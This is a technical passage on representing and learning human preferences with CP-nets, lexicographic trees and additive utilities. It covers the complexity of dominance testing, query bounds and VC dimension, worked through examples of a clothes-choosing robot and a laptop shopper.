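Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this method to display medical records. A doctor's CP-net covers six items, including a CT scan, an X-ray and some notes. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and finds the best way to show the rest.

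The method is less useful for shopping from a catalogue, because the best combination may not be available. But an agent can put the catalogue in an order that never contradicts the CP-net. For each pair of items, it looks for attributes on which the items differ but whose parents, parents' parents and so on all have the same values in both items. If one item has the better value on such an attribute, the other item cannot be better overall. With 20 attributes and 100 items, sorting this way takes roughly 200,000 steps. No item in the catalogue beats the one at the top, so the agent can reasonably recommend it.

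This order doesn't show whether Susan prefers an item to the next one down or her rules leave the pair unranked. The robot may need to check this before asking her, because her rules may already imply the answer. Deciding whether a model implies that one given outcome is better than another is called *dominance testing*.

With a CP-net, a dominance test can require a detour. The diner's rules imply that she prefers meat with fish soup and red wine to fish with fish soup and white wine. The soup is the same in both dinners, but to get from the second to the first we have to change it twice:

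1. Change the soup from fish to vegetable, because the main course is fish.
2. Change the wine from white to red, because the soup is now vegetable.
3. Change the main course from fish to meat.
4. Change the soup back to fish, because the main course is now meat.

If the attributes form a chain like this one, the last attribute needs to change at most once, the one before it at most twice, and so on. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that is at most 210 flips. Boutilier and colleagues found a test whose running time grows with the square of the number of attributes when each has at most one parent. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, report that linear time is enough. A linear-time test can't list all the flips, because even the shortest series can have quadratic length.

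Susan's shirt has two parents, so her CP-net doesn't qualify. But its graph has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, and yes-or-no CP-nets like this have a polynomial-time test if we limit the number of parents. With at most two parents per attribute, the bound on the running time grows as n⁷. For 20 attributes, n⁷ is 1.28 billion, while there are only about 10 million swaps, so searching all of them might be faster.

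Dominance testing is NP-hard for acyclic CP-nets in general, and *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) reports that it is NP-hard even if no attribute has more than three parents. As of 2018, nobody knew whether the problem is in NP for all acyclic CP-nets with yes-or-no attributes. The obvious proof that one outcome is preferred to another is a series of improving flips, but the number of flips can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so the proof may take too long to check.

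### Turning planning problems into preferences

If the graph can contain cycles, dominance testing is PSPACE-complete. Goldsmith and colleagues proved this by connecting the problem to planning, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, a robot can pick up a cup if the robot is in the kitchen. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

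Boutilier and colleagues had already shown how to turn a dominance test into a planning problem. The worse outcome is the starting state, the better one is the goal, and each improving flip is an action, so a planning program can do dominance tests. To prove that dominance testing is as hard as planning, Goldsmith and colleagues had to show the reverse, that any planning problem can be turned into a CP-net. For example, a robot's action of picking up a cup in the kitchen becomes the rule that, if the robot is in the kitchen, holding the cup is better than not holding it, all else equal.

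This simple translation has three problems, which they solved by adding attributes:

- If the robot can walk into the kitchen and out again, each position would be better than the other. They add a counter that goes up with every action, so the robot can never return to an earlier state. With n yes-or-no attributes, a counter can reach 2ⁿ − 1, which is enough because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice.
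- An action may have several effects, but a flip changes only one attribute. For each action, they add an attribute that means the action is in progress. The flips turn this attribute on, make the changes one by one and turn it off again.
- A CP-net must give a preferred value in every situation, but there may be no action that applies. They give each attribute a twin, which changes only when an action allows it. The original attribute then copies its twin.

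In the finished CP-net, the goal is preferred to the starting state if and only if a plan exists. A fast method for comparing outcomes would therefore also be a fast method for planning.

The proof requires CP-nets whose rules are short logical conditions instead of full tables, because each twin depends on all the other attributes and its table would be exponentially long. The result also describes only the worst case, and Boutilier and colleagues give search methods that are often much faster. For Susan's clothes, the robot could check all eight outfits.

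### Ranking every pair

A *lexicographic preference tree* compares outcomes on the most important attribute first and moves to the next only if they tie. In an example from Booth, Chevaleyre and Lang, a woman buying a computer prefers any laptop to any desktop. She then compares laptops by colour, but might compare desktops by optical drive. Both the order of importance and the preferred values can therefore depend on earlier attributes. If the tree includes every attribute and allows no ties, it ranks all pairs of outcomes, and each comparison takes at most one step per attribute. But it allows no trade-offs, so if price comes first, a flight that costs a cent less wins even if it has three more stops. *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* relaxes this restriction by letting a tree treat several attributes as one. Fargier and Mengin point out that a tree that groups all the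 attributes together can express any ordering, but only by listing every outcome.

An *additive utility* gives each value of each attribute a score and adds up the scores. Twenty yes-or-no attributes need only 20 numbers, since one value of each can score zero. Additive utilities can express trade-offs, such as a shorter walk to work making up for a smaller flat. They can also express a fixed order of importance, if each attribute's score outweighs all the less important ones combined. But Susan prefers a red shirt to a white one with matching clothes, and the reverse with clashing ones. An additive utility cannot express this, because it gives each shirt the same score whatever she wears with it.

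A *generalised additive utility* solves this by giving scores to groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Suppose a black jacket is worth 5 points, black trousers 4, and the right shirt for the combination 2. The table compares the resulting scores with the ranking from a tree that puts the jacket first, then the trousers, then the shirt.

| Jacket | Trousers | Shirt | Place in the tree's ranking | Score |
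|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Red | 1 | 11 |
| Black | Black | White | 2 | 9 |
| Black | White | White | 3 | 7 |
| Black | White | Red | 4 | 5 |
| White | Black | White | 5 | 6 |
| White | Black | Red | 6 | 4 |
| White | White | Red | 7 | 2 |
| White | White | White | 8 | 0 |

Both rankings are consistent with Susan's six rules, but they differ on the fourth and fifth outfits. No tree that orders outfits one attribute at a time can produce the ranking given by the scores. But like any single utility function, the scores cannot represent outcomes that Susan finds incomparable.

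With generalised additive utilities, comparing two outcomes is easy but finding the best one can be NP-hard. An example is the earlier problem of placing as few cameras as possible so that every road has a camera at one or both ends. If an outcome loses one point for each camera and two for each road without one, the highest-scoring outcome solves the problem, even though each deduction depends on at most two junctions.

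### A simple preference that none of these models can express briefly

Suppose a corridor has 20 switches, and flipping any one of them toggles the light. Someone wants the light on, and we describe each outcome by the positions of the switches.

A lexicographic tree cannot start with any single switch, because the light can be on whether that switch is up or down. In a CP-net, the best position for each switch depends on the other 19, so the net needs 20 tables with 524,288 rows each. Even these tables would rank only pairs of outcomes that differ in one switch, because one improving flip turns the light on and no further flip can improve the outcome.

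Adding up scores doesn't work either, unless one of the scores depends on all 20 switches. Suppose a score leaves out one switch. Flipping that switch pairs each outcome where the light is on with one where it is off, and both get the same score, so the score's total over all the "on" outcomes equals its total over all the "off" outcomes. The same is true of any sum of such scores. But every "on" outcome is supposed to score higher than every "off" outcome, so the "on" total has to be higher. A table for a score that depends on all 20 switches could need over a million entries.

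All of these models could express the preference in one line if the description of an outcome included whether the light is on.

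## What does it cost to learn a conditional preference network?

If an agent knew which attributes depend on which, it could learn a CP-net by asking one comparison query for each row of each table. Susan's evening clothes would take six queries. But the agent usually has to find each attribute's parents as well, and with 1,000 attributes, a single attribute could have any of 498,501 pairs of parents. Koriche and Zanuttini expect recommender systems to face this problem, since these systems may describe products with thousands of attributes when only a few matter to the buyer.

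Sachdev's *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories* describes an algorithm that works out a person's "all else equal" preferences exactly. But the algorithm starts from the person's complete ordering, so it can need exponentially many comparisons.

Koriche and Zanuttini instead let the agent use membership and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the agent asks whether Susan prefers one outfit to another. If she says no, she may prefer the other outfit or be unable to rank them. In an equivalence query, the agent proposes an entire CP-net, and a counterexample is a pair of outfits that the net gets wrong. An agent that acts on its current net and waits for Susan to correct it gets much the same information as it would from equivalence queries, so these queries can model learning by observation.

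### Learning from corrections alone

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that an agent cannot learn a CP-net efficiently from equivalence queries alone, even if every counterexample is a swap. To see why, suppose a catalogue describes laptops by 1,024 yes-or-no features, one of which is an extended warranty. A shopper wants the warranty only on laptops with ten particular other features. The agent knows this but not which ten features they are, so there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possibilities.

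An opponent can choose counterexamples that tell the agent almost nothing:

- If the agent's net never favours the warranty, the opponent points to a laptop with every feature. The shopper would want the warranty on that laptop whichever ten features she has in mind, so this rules out none of the possibilities.
- If the net favours the warranty in some situation, the opponent picks a laptop that fits the situation but has only 20 of the features, and reveals that the shopper doesn't want the warranty on it. This rules out only the 184,756 sets of ten that fit within those 20.

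The opponent can always find such a laptop if the agent's net has no more than about a million rules, because a complete table of that size covers at most 20 parents. So the agent may need more than 10¹⁸ corrections.

A real shopper isn't trying to be unhelpful, so her corrections may be far more informative than those in the proof. The proof shows only that no method is guaranteed to learn from a polynomial number of corrections. For the same reason, an agent that predicts her choices and learns from its errors isn't guaranteed to make only a polynomial number of errors.

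If the agent can also choose its own comparisons, it can ask whether she would want the warranty on a laptop with half the features missing, and narrow down the ten from there. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm, which uses both kinds of query, needs at most 1,045 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries for this shopper. Most of the equivalence queries fill in the warranty's 1,024-row table.

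### How Susan's robot learns

Susan's clothes illustrate the algorithm. Her robot starts with an empty CP-net. Before each ceremony, it lays out the outfit that its current net ranks best among her clean clothes. If Susan doesn't like the outfit, she changes one item, which is all she has time for before she leaves. Her outfit and the robot's then form a swap, which is a counterexample to the net. The next morning, the robot may ask her a few comparison queries.

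Suppose the robot has learned only that Susan prefers a black jacket to a white one. On the first evening, her white trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket and black trousers. It has no rule for shirts and happens to pick a white one. Susan changes into the red shirt. The robot adds the rule that red shirts are better than white ones and stores the outfit she wore.

On the second evening, Susan's black trousers are in the wash. The robot lays out a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and she changes into the white shirt. This contradicts the new rule, so her choice of shirt must depend on something that differed between the two evenings. That could be the trousers, the coat, the hat or the shoes.

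The robot finds the parent by binary search. It goes through the attributes in a fixed order (coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt, shoes) and imagines outfits that combine the start of the first evening's list with the rest of the second evening's. If every item comes from the second evening, Susan prefers a white shirt. If every item comes from the first, she prefers a red one. Her preference must therefore change somewhere in between:

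1. The robot takes the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second. It asks whether she would prefer a red shirt to a white one with these. She says no.
2. It replaces the white trousers with the first evening's black ones and asks again. She says yes.

These two imagined outfits differ only in the trousers, so the trousers must be a parent of the shirt. The robot now has two rules: a red shirt with black trousers, and a white shirt with white trousers. The search can never pick an irrelevant attribute, because it always ends with two situations that differ in one attribute and lead to different answers. Each question halves the number of candidates, so the search takes at most ten questions with 1,000 attributes.

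Koriche and Zanuttini's example ends here, before the robot has discovered that the jacket matters too. The same procedure completes the net in three more evenings:

- With everything clean, the robot has no rule for trousers and happens to lay out white ones. Susan changes into the black pair, and the robot adds a rule.
- With the black jacket in the wash, it lays out a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. Susan changes into the white shirt. Three questions the next morning identify the jacket as the shirt's other parent.
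- With the black jacket and the black trousers both in the wash, the robot has no rule for shirts with all-white clothes and happens to choose white. Susan changes into the red shirt, which fills the last row of the table.

Including the one that taught it about jackets, the robot has needed six corrections and five questions.

In general, the algorithm needs at most |N*| + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. Here n is the number of attributes, e is the number of arrows in the smallest CP-net that represents the person's preferences, and |N*| is the total number of rules and arrows in that net. Susan's net has six rules and two arrows, so the limits are nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. If the robot had to consider 1,000 attributes and she still cared about only three, the limit on equivalence queries would stay at nine and the limit on membership queries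 would rise to 20. Learning theorists call such an algorithm *attribute-efficient*, because the number of queries it needs depends mostly on how complicated her preferences are and only slightly on the number of attributes.

All the membership queries are about swaps. Koriche and Zanuttini chose swaps partly because market researchers had observed that people can meaningfully compare only options that differ in very few attributes. But they proved their bounds mathematically and did not test the algorithm on people.

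The bounds also depend on writing preferences as full tables. The laptop shopper's preference is short to state, yet its table has 1,024 rows. An algorithm that learned the short statement directly might need far fewer queries. Koriche and Zanuttini showed that finding such an algorithm for all CP-nets, including those with gaps in their tables, would be at least as hard as finding one that learns arbitrary rules of the form "A and B, or C and not D" from the same kinds of query. That was a long-standing open problem in 2010, when they wrote. Their own algorithm also doesn't cover ties or networks with cycles.

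#### Learning from a choice of flight

Susan's corrections to her outfits are always swaps, but the flights she chooses between usually differ in several ways. Koriche and Zanuttini have another algorithm for such comparisons, which works if no attribute has more than one parent.

In their example, the robot knows only that Susan prefers to fly one day before a conference rather than two. It lists three flights, with a night flight in economy class at the top. She books the next one, a daytime flight in business class. The two flights differ in departure time and ticket class, so the robot investigates both attributes.

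The learner starts with ticket class and constructs two flights that differ in every other attribute. For each flight, it asks the traveler whether she prefers business to economy and whether she prefers economy to business. Her answers show that her preference depends on another attribute, which three more questions identify as departure time. She wants business class at night so she can sleep, but economy during the day. Seven questions about departure time then show that she prefers a daytime flight if she leaves one day before the conference and a night flight if she leaves two days before.

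After one booking, the robot has filled two tables, but Susan has had to answer 14 questions. In general, this algorithm needs at most four membership queries for each attribute that matters, plus ⌈log₂ n⌉ for each arrow. It also needs at most one more equivalence query than there are attributes that matter.

### Can anyone answer an equivalence query?

Alanazi and colleagues object that we cannot expect an online shopper to answer an equivalence query, which would require her to read a CP-net and verify that it captures all her preferences. They know of practical uses for such queries only where a program answers them, for example when software checks a guess about how another program behaves.

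Koriche and Zanuttini reply that nobody has to show Susan a CP-net. The robot can act on its net until she corrects it, or check the net against a list of her past comparisons until it finds one that doesn't fit. Either way, it never needs more corrections than the worst-case number of equivalence queries.

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that this interpretation applies to shopping. A shopping system is meant to find the best product, while an equivalence query tests the system's predictions about every pair of products. They see no realistic situation in which a shopper would correct all of those predictions.

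Corrections do seem a good substitute in Susan's case, because the robot dresses her repeatedly and a wrong shirt does little harm. But if she stops correcting it, that doesn't prove the net is right. If her black jacket were never in the wash, the robot might never learn which shirt she prefers with a white jacket, though it could still dress her well without knowing her whole ordering. She may also be too rushed to fix a bad outfit, and the robot would wrongly take this as approval. If an agent that buys things books the wrong flight, the correction may come too late, so it would do better to show her a list first.

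### Using comparison queries alone

To avoid equivalence queries, Alanazi and colleagues designed algorithms that use only membership queries about swaps. The simplest works when every attribute is yes-or-no and has at most one parent, and the person has a preference about every attribute.

For each attribute, the agent asks two questions in situations that differ in every other attribute. For example, the diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. The agent asks which wine she would like with a meat main course and fish soup, and she says white. It then asks about a fish main course and vegetable soup, and she says red. Since her answers differ, the wine must have a parent. The agent then repeats the first question with only the soup changed, and she says red. The soup is therefore the parent, and the agent already knows which wine she prefers with each soup. If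 her first two answers had been the same, the wine would have had no parent.

For n attributes and e arrows, this takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, with the logarithm rounded up. Such a net with 20 attributes can have at most 19 arrows, so learning it takes at most 40 + 19 × 5 = 135 questions, or about eleven minutes at five seconds each. An arbitrary ordering of the same outcomes could take 19.5 million comparisons, which at the same pace would fill more than nine years of eight-hour days.

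The algorithm cannot be improved much. A teacher who already knows the person's preferences could show the agent only the most informative comparisons. The number of comparisons this teacher needs in the worst case is called the *teaching dimension*, and an agent that has to find its own questions can't guarantee that it will need fewer. For this kind of net, the teaching dimension is 2n for n attributes, or 40 for 20.

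Without equivalence queries, the agent needs many more questions when most attributes don't matter. It has to ask each question in both directions, because the person may have no preference, which doubles the maximum from 135 to 270. It also has to ask about every attribute. Suppose the robot had to consider 1,000 attributes of Susan's clothes, each with up to two parents. She might care about the colour of her umbrella for only one of the four combinations of two other attributes. Ruling this out takes at least eight questions, two for each combination. For the 997 attributes she doesn't care about, that makes nearly 8,000 questions. With both kinds of query, the limit was 29 in total, because the robot learns from her corrections which items matter.

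#### The cost of more parents

If an attribute can have several parents, two test situations are no longer enough. Suppose a meal consists of a main course, a soup, a wine and a dessert, and the choice of dessert may depend on up to two of the others. The agent can ask about the dessert in four situations:

| Main course | Soup | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | Fish | Red |
| Meat | Vegetable | White |
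| Fish | Fish | White |
| Fish | Vegetable | Red |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If the diner chooses the same dessert every time, her choice can't depend on any one or two of the other attributes. If her choice varies, the agent finds a parent by binary search, divides the four situations by that parent's value, and looks for further differences within each group.

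Mathematicians call such a list a *universal set*. For n attributes with at most k parents each, the smallest one has at least 2ᵏ situations, and its size grows only with the logarithm of n. The agent has to use the whole list for every attribute.

Alanazi and colleagues think this moderate growth suggests the method is practical. With many attributes, though, the agent would still have to ask more questions than anyone would have the patience to answer. For 800 attributes with up to three parents each, they cite a ready-made universal set of 800 situations, so the agent would ask 640,000 questions before any binary search. A smaller set would need at least eight situations, so the agent would still have to ask at least 6,400 questions.

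If there is no limit on the number of parents, the agent may have to ask about every swap. The worst case is a person with very simple preferences, who always prefers the same value of each attribute, whatever the others are. The agent can't be sure of this until it has checked every situation, because any one it skips could be an exception.

### How rich is the class of CP-nets?

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible combination of answers has a model in the class that fits it. A class with a high VC dimension can fit many different combinations of answers, so the agent needs many answers to narrow it down.

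If we consider only Susan's jacket and trousers, there are four outfits, and the four swaps between them form a square with an outfit at each corner. Whatever she answers about any three of the swaps, some acyclic CP-net fits her answers. But one way of answering all four would make each outfit better than the last all the way round the square, which is impossible if her preferences are consistent. The VC dimension is therefore three.

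The same argument works for any number of yes-or-no attributes. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and any 2ⁿ swaps between them must include a loop. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2ⁿ − 1. Alanazi and colleagues proved that acyclic CP-nets with no limit on the number of parents reach this maximum.

The table gives their results for 20 yes-or-no attributes, assuming that the person has a preference about each one and that all comparisons are swaps.

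| Most parents per attribute | VC dimension | Membership queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | at least 39 | at least 40 |
| 2 | at least 75 | at least 80 |
| 3 | at least 143 | at least 160 |
| 19 (no limit) | 1,048,575 | 10,485,760 |

Without a limit on parents, learning the CP-net can take more than half as many questions as learning a complete ordering, even though the CP-net may leave many pairs unranked. Peter Auer and Philip Long proved in 1999 that even a learner that can also make equivalence queries needs, in the worst case, a total number of queries at least 0.415 times the VC dimension, which is about 435,000 here.

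Koriche and Zanuttini used the VC dimension to argue that their algorithm was close to the best possible, but Alanazi and colleagues found a mistake in their calculation. For seven attributes with up to six parents each, the original formula gives a VC dimension of at least 153, while the true value is 127. The mistake seems to come from allowing an acyclic net more rules than it can have. Some attribute must have no parents, another can have at most one, and so on, so they can't all have large tables. The mistake affects only nets with many parents, and it doesn't change the algorithm or the number of queries it needs. In Alanazi and colleagues' corrected comparison, that number is still fairly close to the lower limit.

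### When answers are missing or wrong

Everything so far assumes that the person answers every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also considered people who fail to answer some questions or answer them wrongly, and who give the same response each time the agent repeats a question. Repeating a question therefore gives the agent no new information, but it can ask similar ones instead.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether someone prefers a red shirt to a white one, all else equal, and there are 20 attributes with at most one parent each. It can repeat the question 19 times, each time changing a different one of the other attributes, such as the coat or the shoes. The correct answer can change only if the agent has changed the shirt's parent, so at least 18 of the 19 questions have the same correct answer as the original, and the agent takes the majority answer.

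Alanazi and colleagues proved that this works if, for every question, the person answers at most seven of the 19 similar questions wrongly. If she says "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly, the limit is 16, and the agent needs the extra questions only when she doesn't answer. If her answers may be wrong, the agent can't tell which ones to check, so it has to replace every question with 19 others. That raises the maximum from 135 questions to 2,565, or from eleven minutes to about three and a half hours.

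These limits hold only if the mistakes are spread out. If each answer had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, about 1% of the majorities, or one or two of the 135, would still be wrong. People's mistakes may also be concentrated on one kind of question. Someone who misunderstands every question about shirts with black trousers will mislead the agent, however often it varies the coat or shoes in those questions.

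No method can learn the network exactly if the answers are wrong for every swap that a row of a table applies to. With 20 attributes, a row applies to 262,144 swaps if its attribute has one parent, so this is unlikely to happen by chance. But if the attribute has 19 parents, each row applies to a single swap, so one wrong answer makes exact learning impossible.

The method also assumes that someone who answers "I don't know" has a preference but hasn't reported it. If she really can't rank the two outcomes, the agent will use her answers to similar questions to infer a preference she doesn't have.

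Other researchers settle for an approximate CP-net. Alanazi and colleagues report that Labernia and colleagues (2017) designed an algorithm that learns one net for a group of people from noisy swaps, treating individual differences as noise, and proved that the learned net is close to the group's. A group net might suit a shop choosing a default order for its catalogue, but it would be less useful to a robot that dresses one person.

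### Learning from recorded comparisons

Often the agent can't ask questions and has only a record of past comparisons. It can't expect to learn the person's preferences exactly, because some attributes may never appear in the record. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more modest goal, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner receives examples drawn at random from an unknown source. With high probability, say 95%, it must find a model that is wrong on only a small share, say 5%, of new examples from the same source.

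This goal lets the agent ignore rare situations. If each laptop has a random half of the features, only about one in 1,024 has all ten that the shopper cares about. A model that never recommends the warranty is then right 99.9% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about the ten features.

About 3,200 random examples are enough to learn an accurate CP-net over 20 yes-or-no attributes, if each attribute has at most two parents and the person has a preference about every attribute. Each attribute then has 191 possible sets of parents and at most 16 ways to fill in its table, which gives at most 3,056²⁰ CP-nets. A net that is wrong on more than 5% of comparisons has less than a 0.95ᵐ chance of fitting m random examples. With 3,200 examples, the chance that any such net fits them all is below 5%. An agent that finds a net fitting all 3,200 can therefore be fairly confident that the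 net is wrong on at most 5% of comparisons.

An online shop might well have that many examples, but finding a net that fits them can take too long. Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for acyclic nets. According to Alanazi and colleagues, it remains NP-hard even when no attribute has more than two parents and the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two attributes. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn such nets from arbitrary comparisons.

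Learning a conditional preference network is difficult because a comparison between outcomes that differ in two attributes has several possible explanations. Suppose Susan prefers a black jacket with a red shirt to a white jacket with a white shirt. She may care about the jacket, the shirt or both, and her preference for one may depend on the other. The explanation the agent chooses restricts how it can explain her other comparisons, so the agent may have to try a huge number of combinations of explanations.

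#### Why swaps are easier

The preference in a swap must come from the table of the attribute that changed, so the agent can work on one attribute at a time. For each attribute, it looks for a small set of parents such that no two swaps have the same parent values but opposite preferences.

The agent also has to avoid cycles, which it can do by building the net one attribute at a time. It starts with an attribute whose swaps it can explain without any parents, then repeatedly adds one whose swaps it can explain with parents already in the net. Adding an attribute never removes an option for the others, so the agent never has to undo a step. If some acyclic net with at most k parents per attribute fits the swaps, this procedure will find one.

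Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm handles swaps and also some comparisons between outcomes that differ in more than one attribute, if the net implies them in a particularly direct way. Koriche and Zanuttini report that its running time grows as nᵏ, where n is the number of attributes and k is the number of parents. For 20 attributes and two parents, n² is 400. For 1,000 attributes and three parents, n³ is a billion, which is still manageable for a computer. According to Alanazi and colleagues, Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) tested the algorithm experimentally and found an efficient way to check whether the net implies a comparison directly enough.

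But a shop's records contain few swaps, because someone choosing between two real laptops usually has to compare several features at once. The shop can't ask her about imaginary laptops after she has left. An agent that can ask questions can choose swaps, which are easier for people to answer and for the agent to learn from.

#### When no attribute depends on another

A simpler case is a CP-net without arrows, in which each attribute has a fixed preferred value. Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, studied how to learn such nets from comparisons between any two outcomes. They considered three definitions of what it means for a net to fit the examples, and the difficulty of learning depends heavily on which one is used.

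Under the strict meaning, the net has to imply every example, so the preferred option must be better on every attribute where the two differ. If someone prefers a cheap direct flight to an expensive one with a stop, the agent can conclude that she prefers cheap to expensive and direct to indirect. Koriche and Zanuttini report that learning is then possible in polynomial time. But few real choices are like this. If she sometimes takes a cheap flight with a stop over an expensive direct one, and sometimes pays more to avoid a stop, no net without arrows can imply both choices.

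A looser requirement is that the net should not contradict any single example. The flight she chose must then be better on *at least one* of the attributes where the two differ. This allows for trade-offs, but it makes learning much harder. From each choice, the agent now learns that at least one of several statements is true, and it has to find preferred values that satisfy all these conditions at once. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. So recorded choices that involve trade-offs can be hard to learn from, even when no attribute depends on another.

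#### Preferring simpler nets

Real records also contain mistakes, so a net that fits every example may be needlessly complicated. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Gimenez and Mengin (2024) use the minimum description length principle, a general method for balancing fit against simplicity. It favours the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the data encoded using that model.

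In a simple version for 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, naming a parent takes about ten bits. Adding the first parent to a table also adds one row, which takes one more bit. The parent is therefore worth including only if it shortens the description of the person's choices by more than about eleven bits. Accounting for a single odd choice of shirt would rarely save that much, but accounting for a regular habit of matching shirts to trousers would.

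## Are lexicographic and additive models cheaper to learn?

CP-nets are hard to fit to recorded comparisons because a single choice can have many explanations. In a lexicographic preference tree, the choice depends only on the most important attribute on which the two outcomes differ. An additive utility gives each attribute its own score and sums the scores. Both models exclude many orderings that people might have, which makes some versions of them far easier to learn.

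### Six classes of lexicographic tree

*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) divides lexicographic trees into six classes. The order of importance can be the same for all outcomes, or it can vary, as when a shopper looks first at the colour of a laptop but first at the optical drive of a desktop. The preferred value of each attribute can be known to the agent in advance (a low price, say), unknown but the same for all outcomes, or unknown and dependent on more important attributes.

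The table shows what learning each class requires when there are 20 yes-or-no attributes. The last column shows how hard it is to find a tree that agrees with every recorded comparison, if such a tree exists.

| Order of importance | Preferred values | Questions needed | VC dimension | Fitting a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all outcomes | Known in advance | 61 | at most 20 | polynomial |
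| Same for all outcomes | Unknown, same for all outcomes | 81 | 20 | polynomial |
| Same for all outcomes | Depend on other attributes | 1,048,636 | 1,048,575 | polynomial |
| Varies | Known in advance | about 768,000 | at most 768,000 | polynomial |
| Varies | Unknown, same for all outcomes | about 768,000 | at most 768,000 | NP-complete |
| Varies | Depend on other attributes | about 1.8 million | 1,048,575 | polynomial |

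The number of questions needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of trees in the class. For example, n attributes have n! orders of importance and 2ⁿ combinations of preferred values, which gives n + log₂(n!) questions. The counting argument used for complete orderings also shows that no method can guarantee fewer. Booth and colleagues describe methods that reach this minimum, apart from rounding. The VC dimension can't exceed this number either, because a class needs a different tree for each combination of answers it can fit.

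The simplest trees take very few questions to learn. With 20 attributes, an agent can first ask one question about each, such as whether the shopper prefers yellow or black, all else equal. It can then sort the attributes by importance. To find out whether colour matters more than the drive, it asks her to choose between a computer with the better colour and the worse drive and one with the worse colour and the better drive. Sorting by insertion takes at most 69 questions, so the agent asks at most 89 in total, which takes less than eight minutes at five seconds each. The answers are enough to rank all 1,048,576 outcomes, and no question compares outcomes that differ in more than two attributes.

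Learning takes far more data once the preferred values or the order of importance can depend on other attributes. The least important attribute could then have a different preferred value for each of the 524,288 combinations of the other 19. Booth and colleagues don't consider this hopeless in practice, because decision trees, a standard tool in machine learning, have a VC dimension of about the same size and programs have learned them with great success.

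### Fitting a tree to five choices

Fitting a tree to existing examples is easy for five of the six classes, even where learning the whole ordering would take a million questions. A small example adapted from Booth and colleagues shows how it works. A shopper has made five choices between computers:

1. She preferred a yellow laptop with a DVD writer to a black laptop with a writer.
2. She preferred a yellow laptop with a writer to a yellow laptop with a plain DVD reader.
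3. She preferred a yellow desktop with a writer to a black desktop with a reader.
4. She preferred a black desktop with a reader to a yellow desktop with a reader.
5. She preferred a black desktop with a writer to a yellow desktop with a reader.

The program builds the tree from the top. At each step, it looks for an attribute that doesn't contradict any choice the tree has yet to account for. It can start with the type of computer, because in every choice both computers were of the same type. Her choices don't show which type she prefers, so the program guesses laptops. It then deals with laptops and desktops separately.

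For laptops, colour can come next because choice 1 favours yellow and choice 2 is a tie on colour. The drive comes last, with writers preferred because of choice 2. For desktops, colour can't come next, because choice 3 favours yellow while choices 4 and 5 favour black. The drive can come next, because choices 3 and 5 both favour a writer and choice 4 is a tie. Only choice 4 is still undecided, so the program puts colour last and prefers black.

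The tree agrees with all five choices and ranks all 28 pairs of computers. But 16 of those pairs consist of a laptop and a desktop, and their ranking depends entirely on the program's guess. An agent that treated the tree as the shopper's complete ordering would be overconfident about more than half of the pairs.

The program never has to undo a step, because if some tree fits the examples, moving an attribute that contradicts none of them up to the current position gives another tree that fits. It is also fast, because its tree never has more branches than there are examples.

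This fails when the order of importance can vary but each attribute must have the same preferred value everywhere. Suppose the shopper preferred a yellow laptop with a writer both to a black laptop with a reader and to a yellow laptop with a reader. The program might put colour first for laptops, with yellow preferred. Among desktops, however, she preferred a black one with a reader to a yellow one with a writer, and a black one with a writer to a yellow one with a reader. She chose the reader once and the writer once, so colour has to come first for desktops, with black preferred. Black must then be preferred for laptops too, so the program has to go back and put the drive first for them. With many attributes and branches, it may have to try a huge number of combinations, and Booth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete.

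### When no tree fits

If the shopper makes mistakes, or doesn't follow a lexicographic tree at all, every attribute may contradict some of her choices. The agent then has to select which choices its tree will contradict. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the tree that contradicts the fewest choices is NP-complete, even when the preferred values are already known and the order of importance is the same for all outcomes. Booth and colleagues extended this result to all six classes.

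Examples in which two outcomes differ in exactly two attributes show why it is hard. If someone gives up the better colour to get the better drive, the drive matters more to her. Each such example therefore compares two attributes, and the program has to find the ranking of the attributes that contradicts the fewest comparisons. This is the same NP-hard problem as finding the best ranking of outcomes when a person's answers conflict.

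There are usually far fewer attributes than outcomes, though, so an exact search is sometimes practical. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, by Moussa and Liu (2019), describes a program that stores one result for each set of attributes, much like the exact method for ranking a short list of outcomes. They tested it on simulated choices among objects with ten attributes of five values each, after reversing 15% of the choices at random. They also tested a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random trees and repeatedly keeps and reshuffles the best ones. Its accuracy on new choices was within one percentage point of the exact program's, but it took longer to run. The exact program's running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so with 30 attributes an approximate method would be the only realistic option.

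### Learning from sales alone

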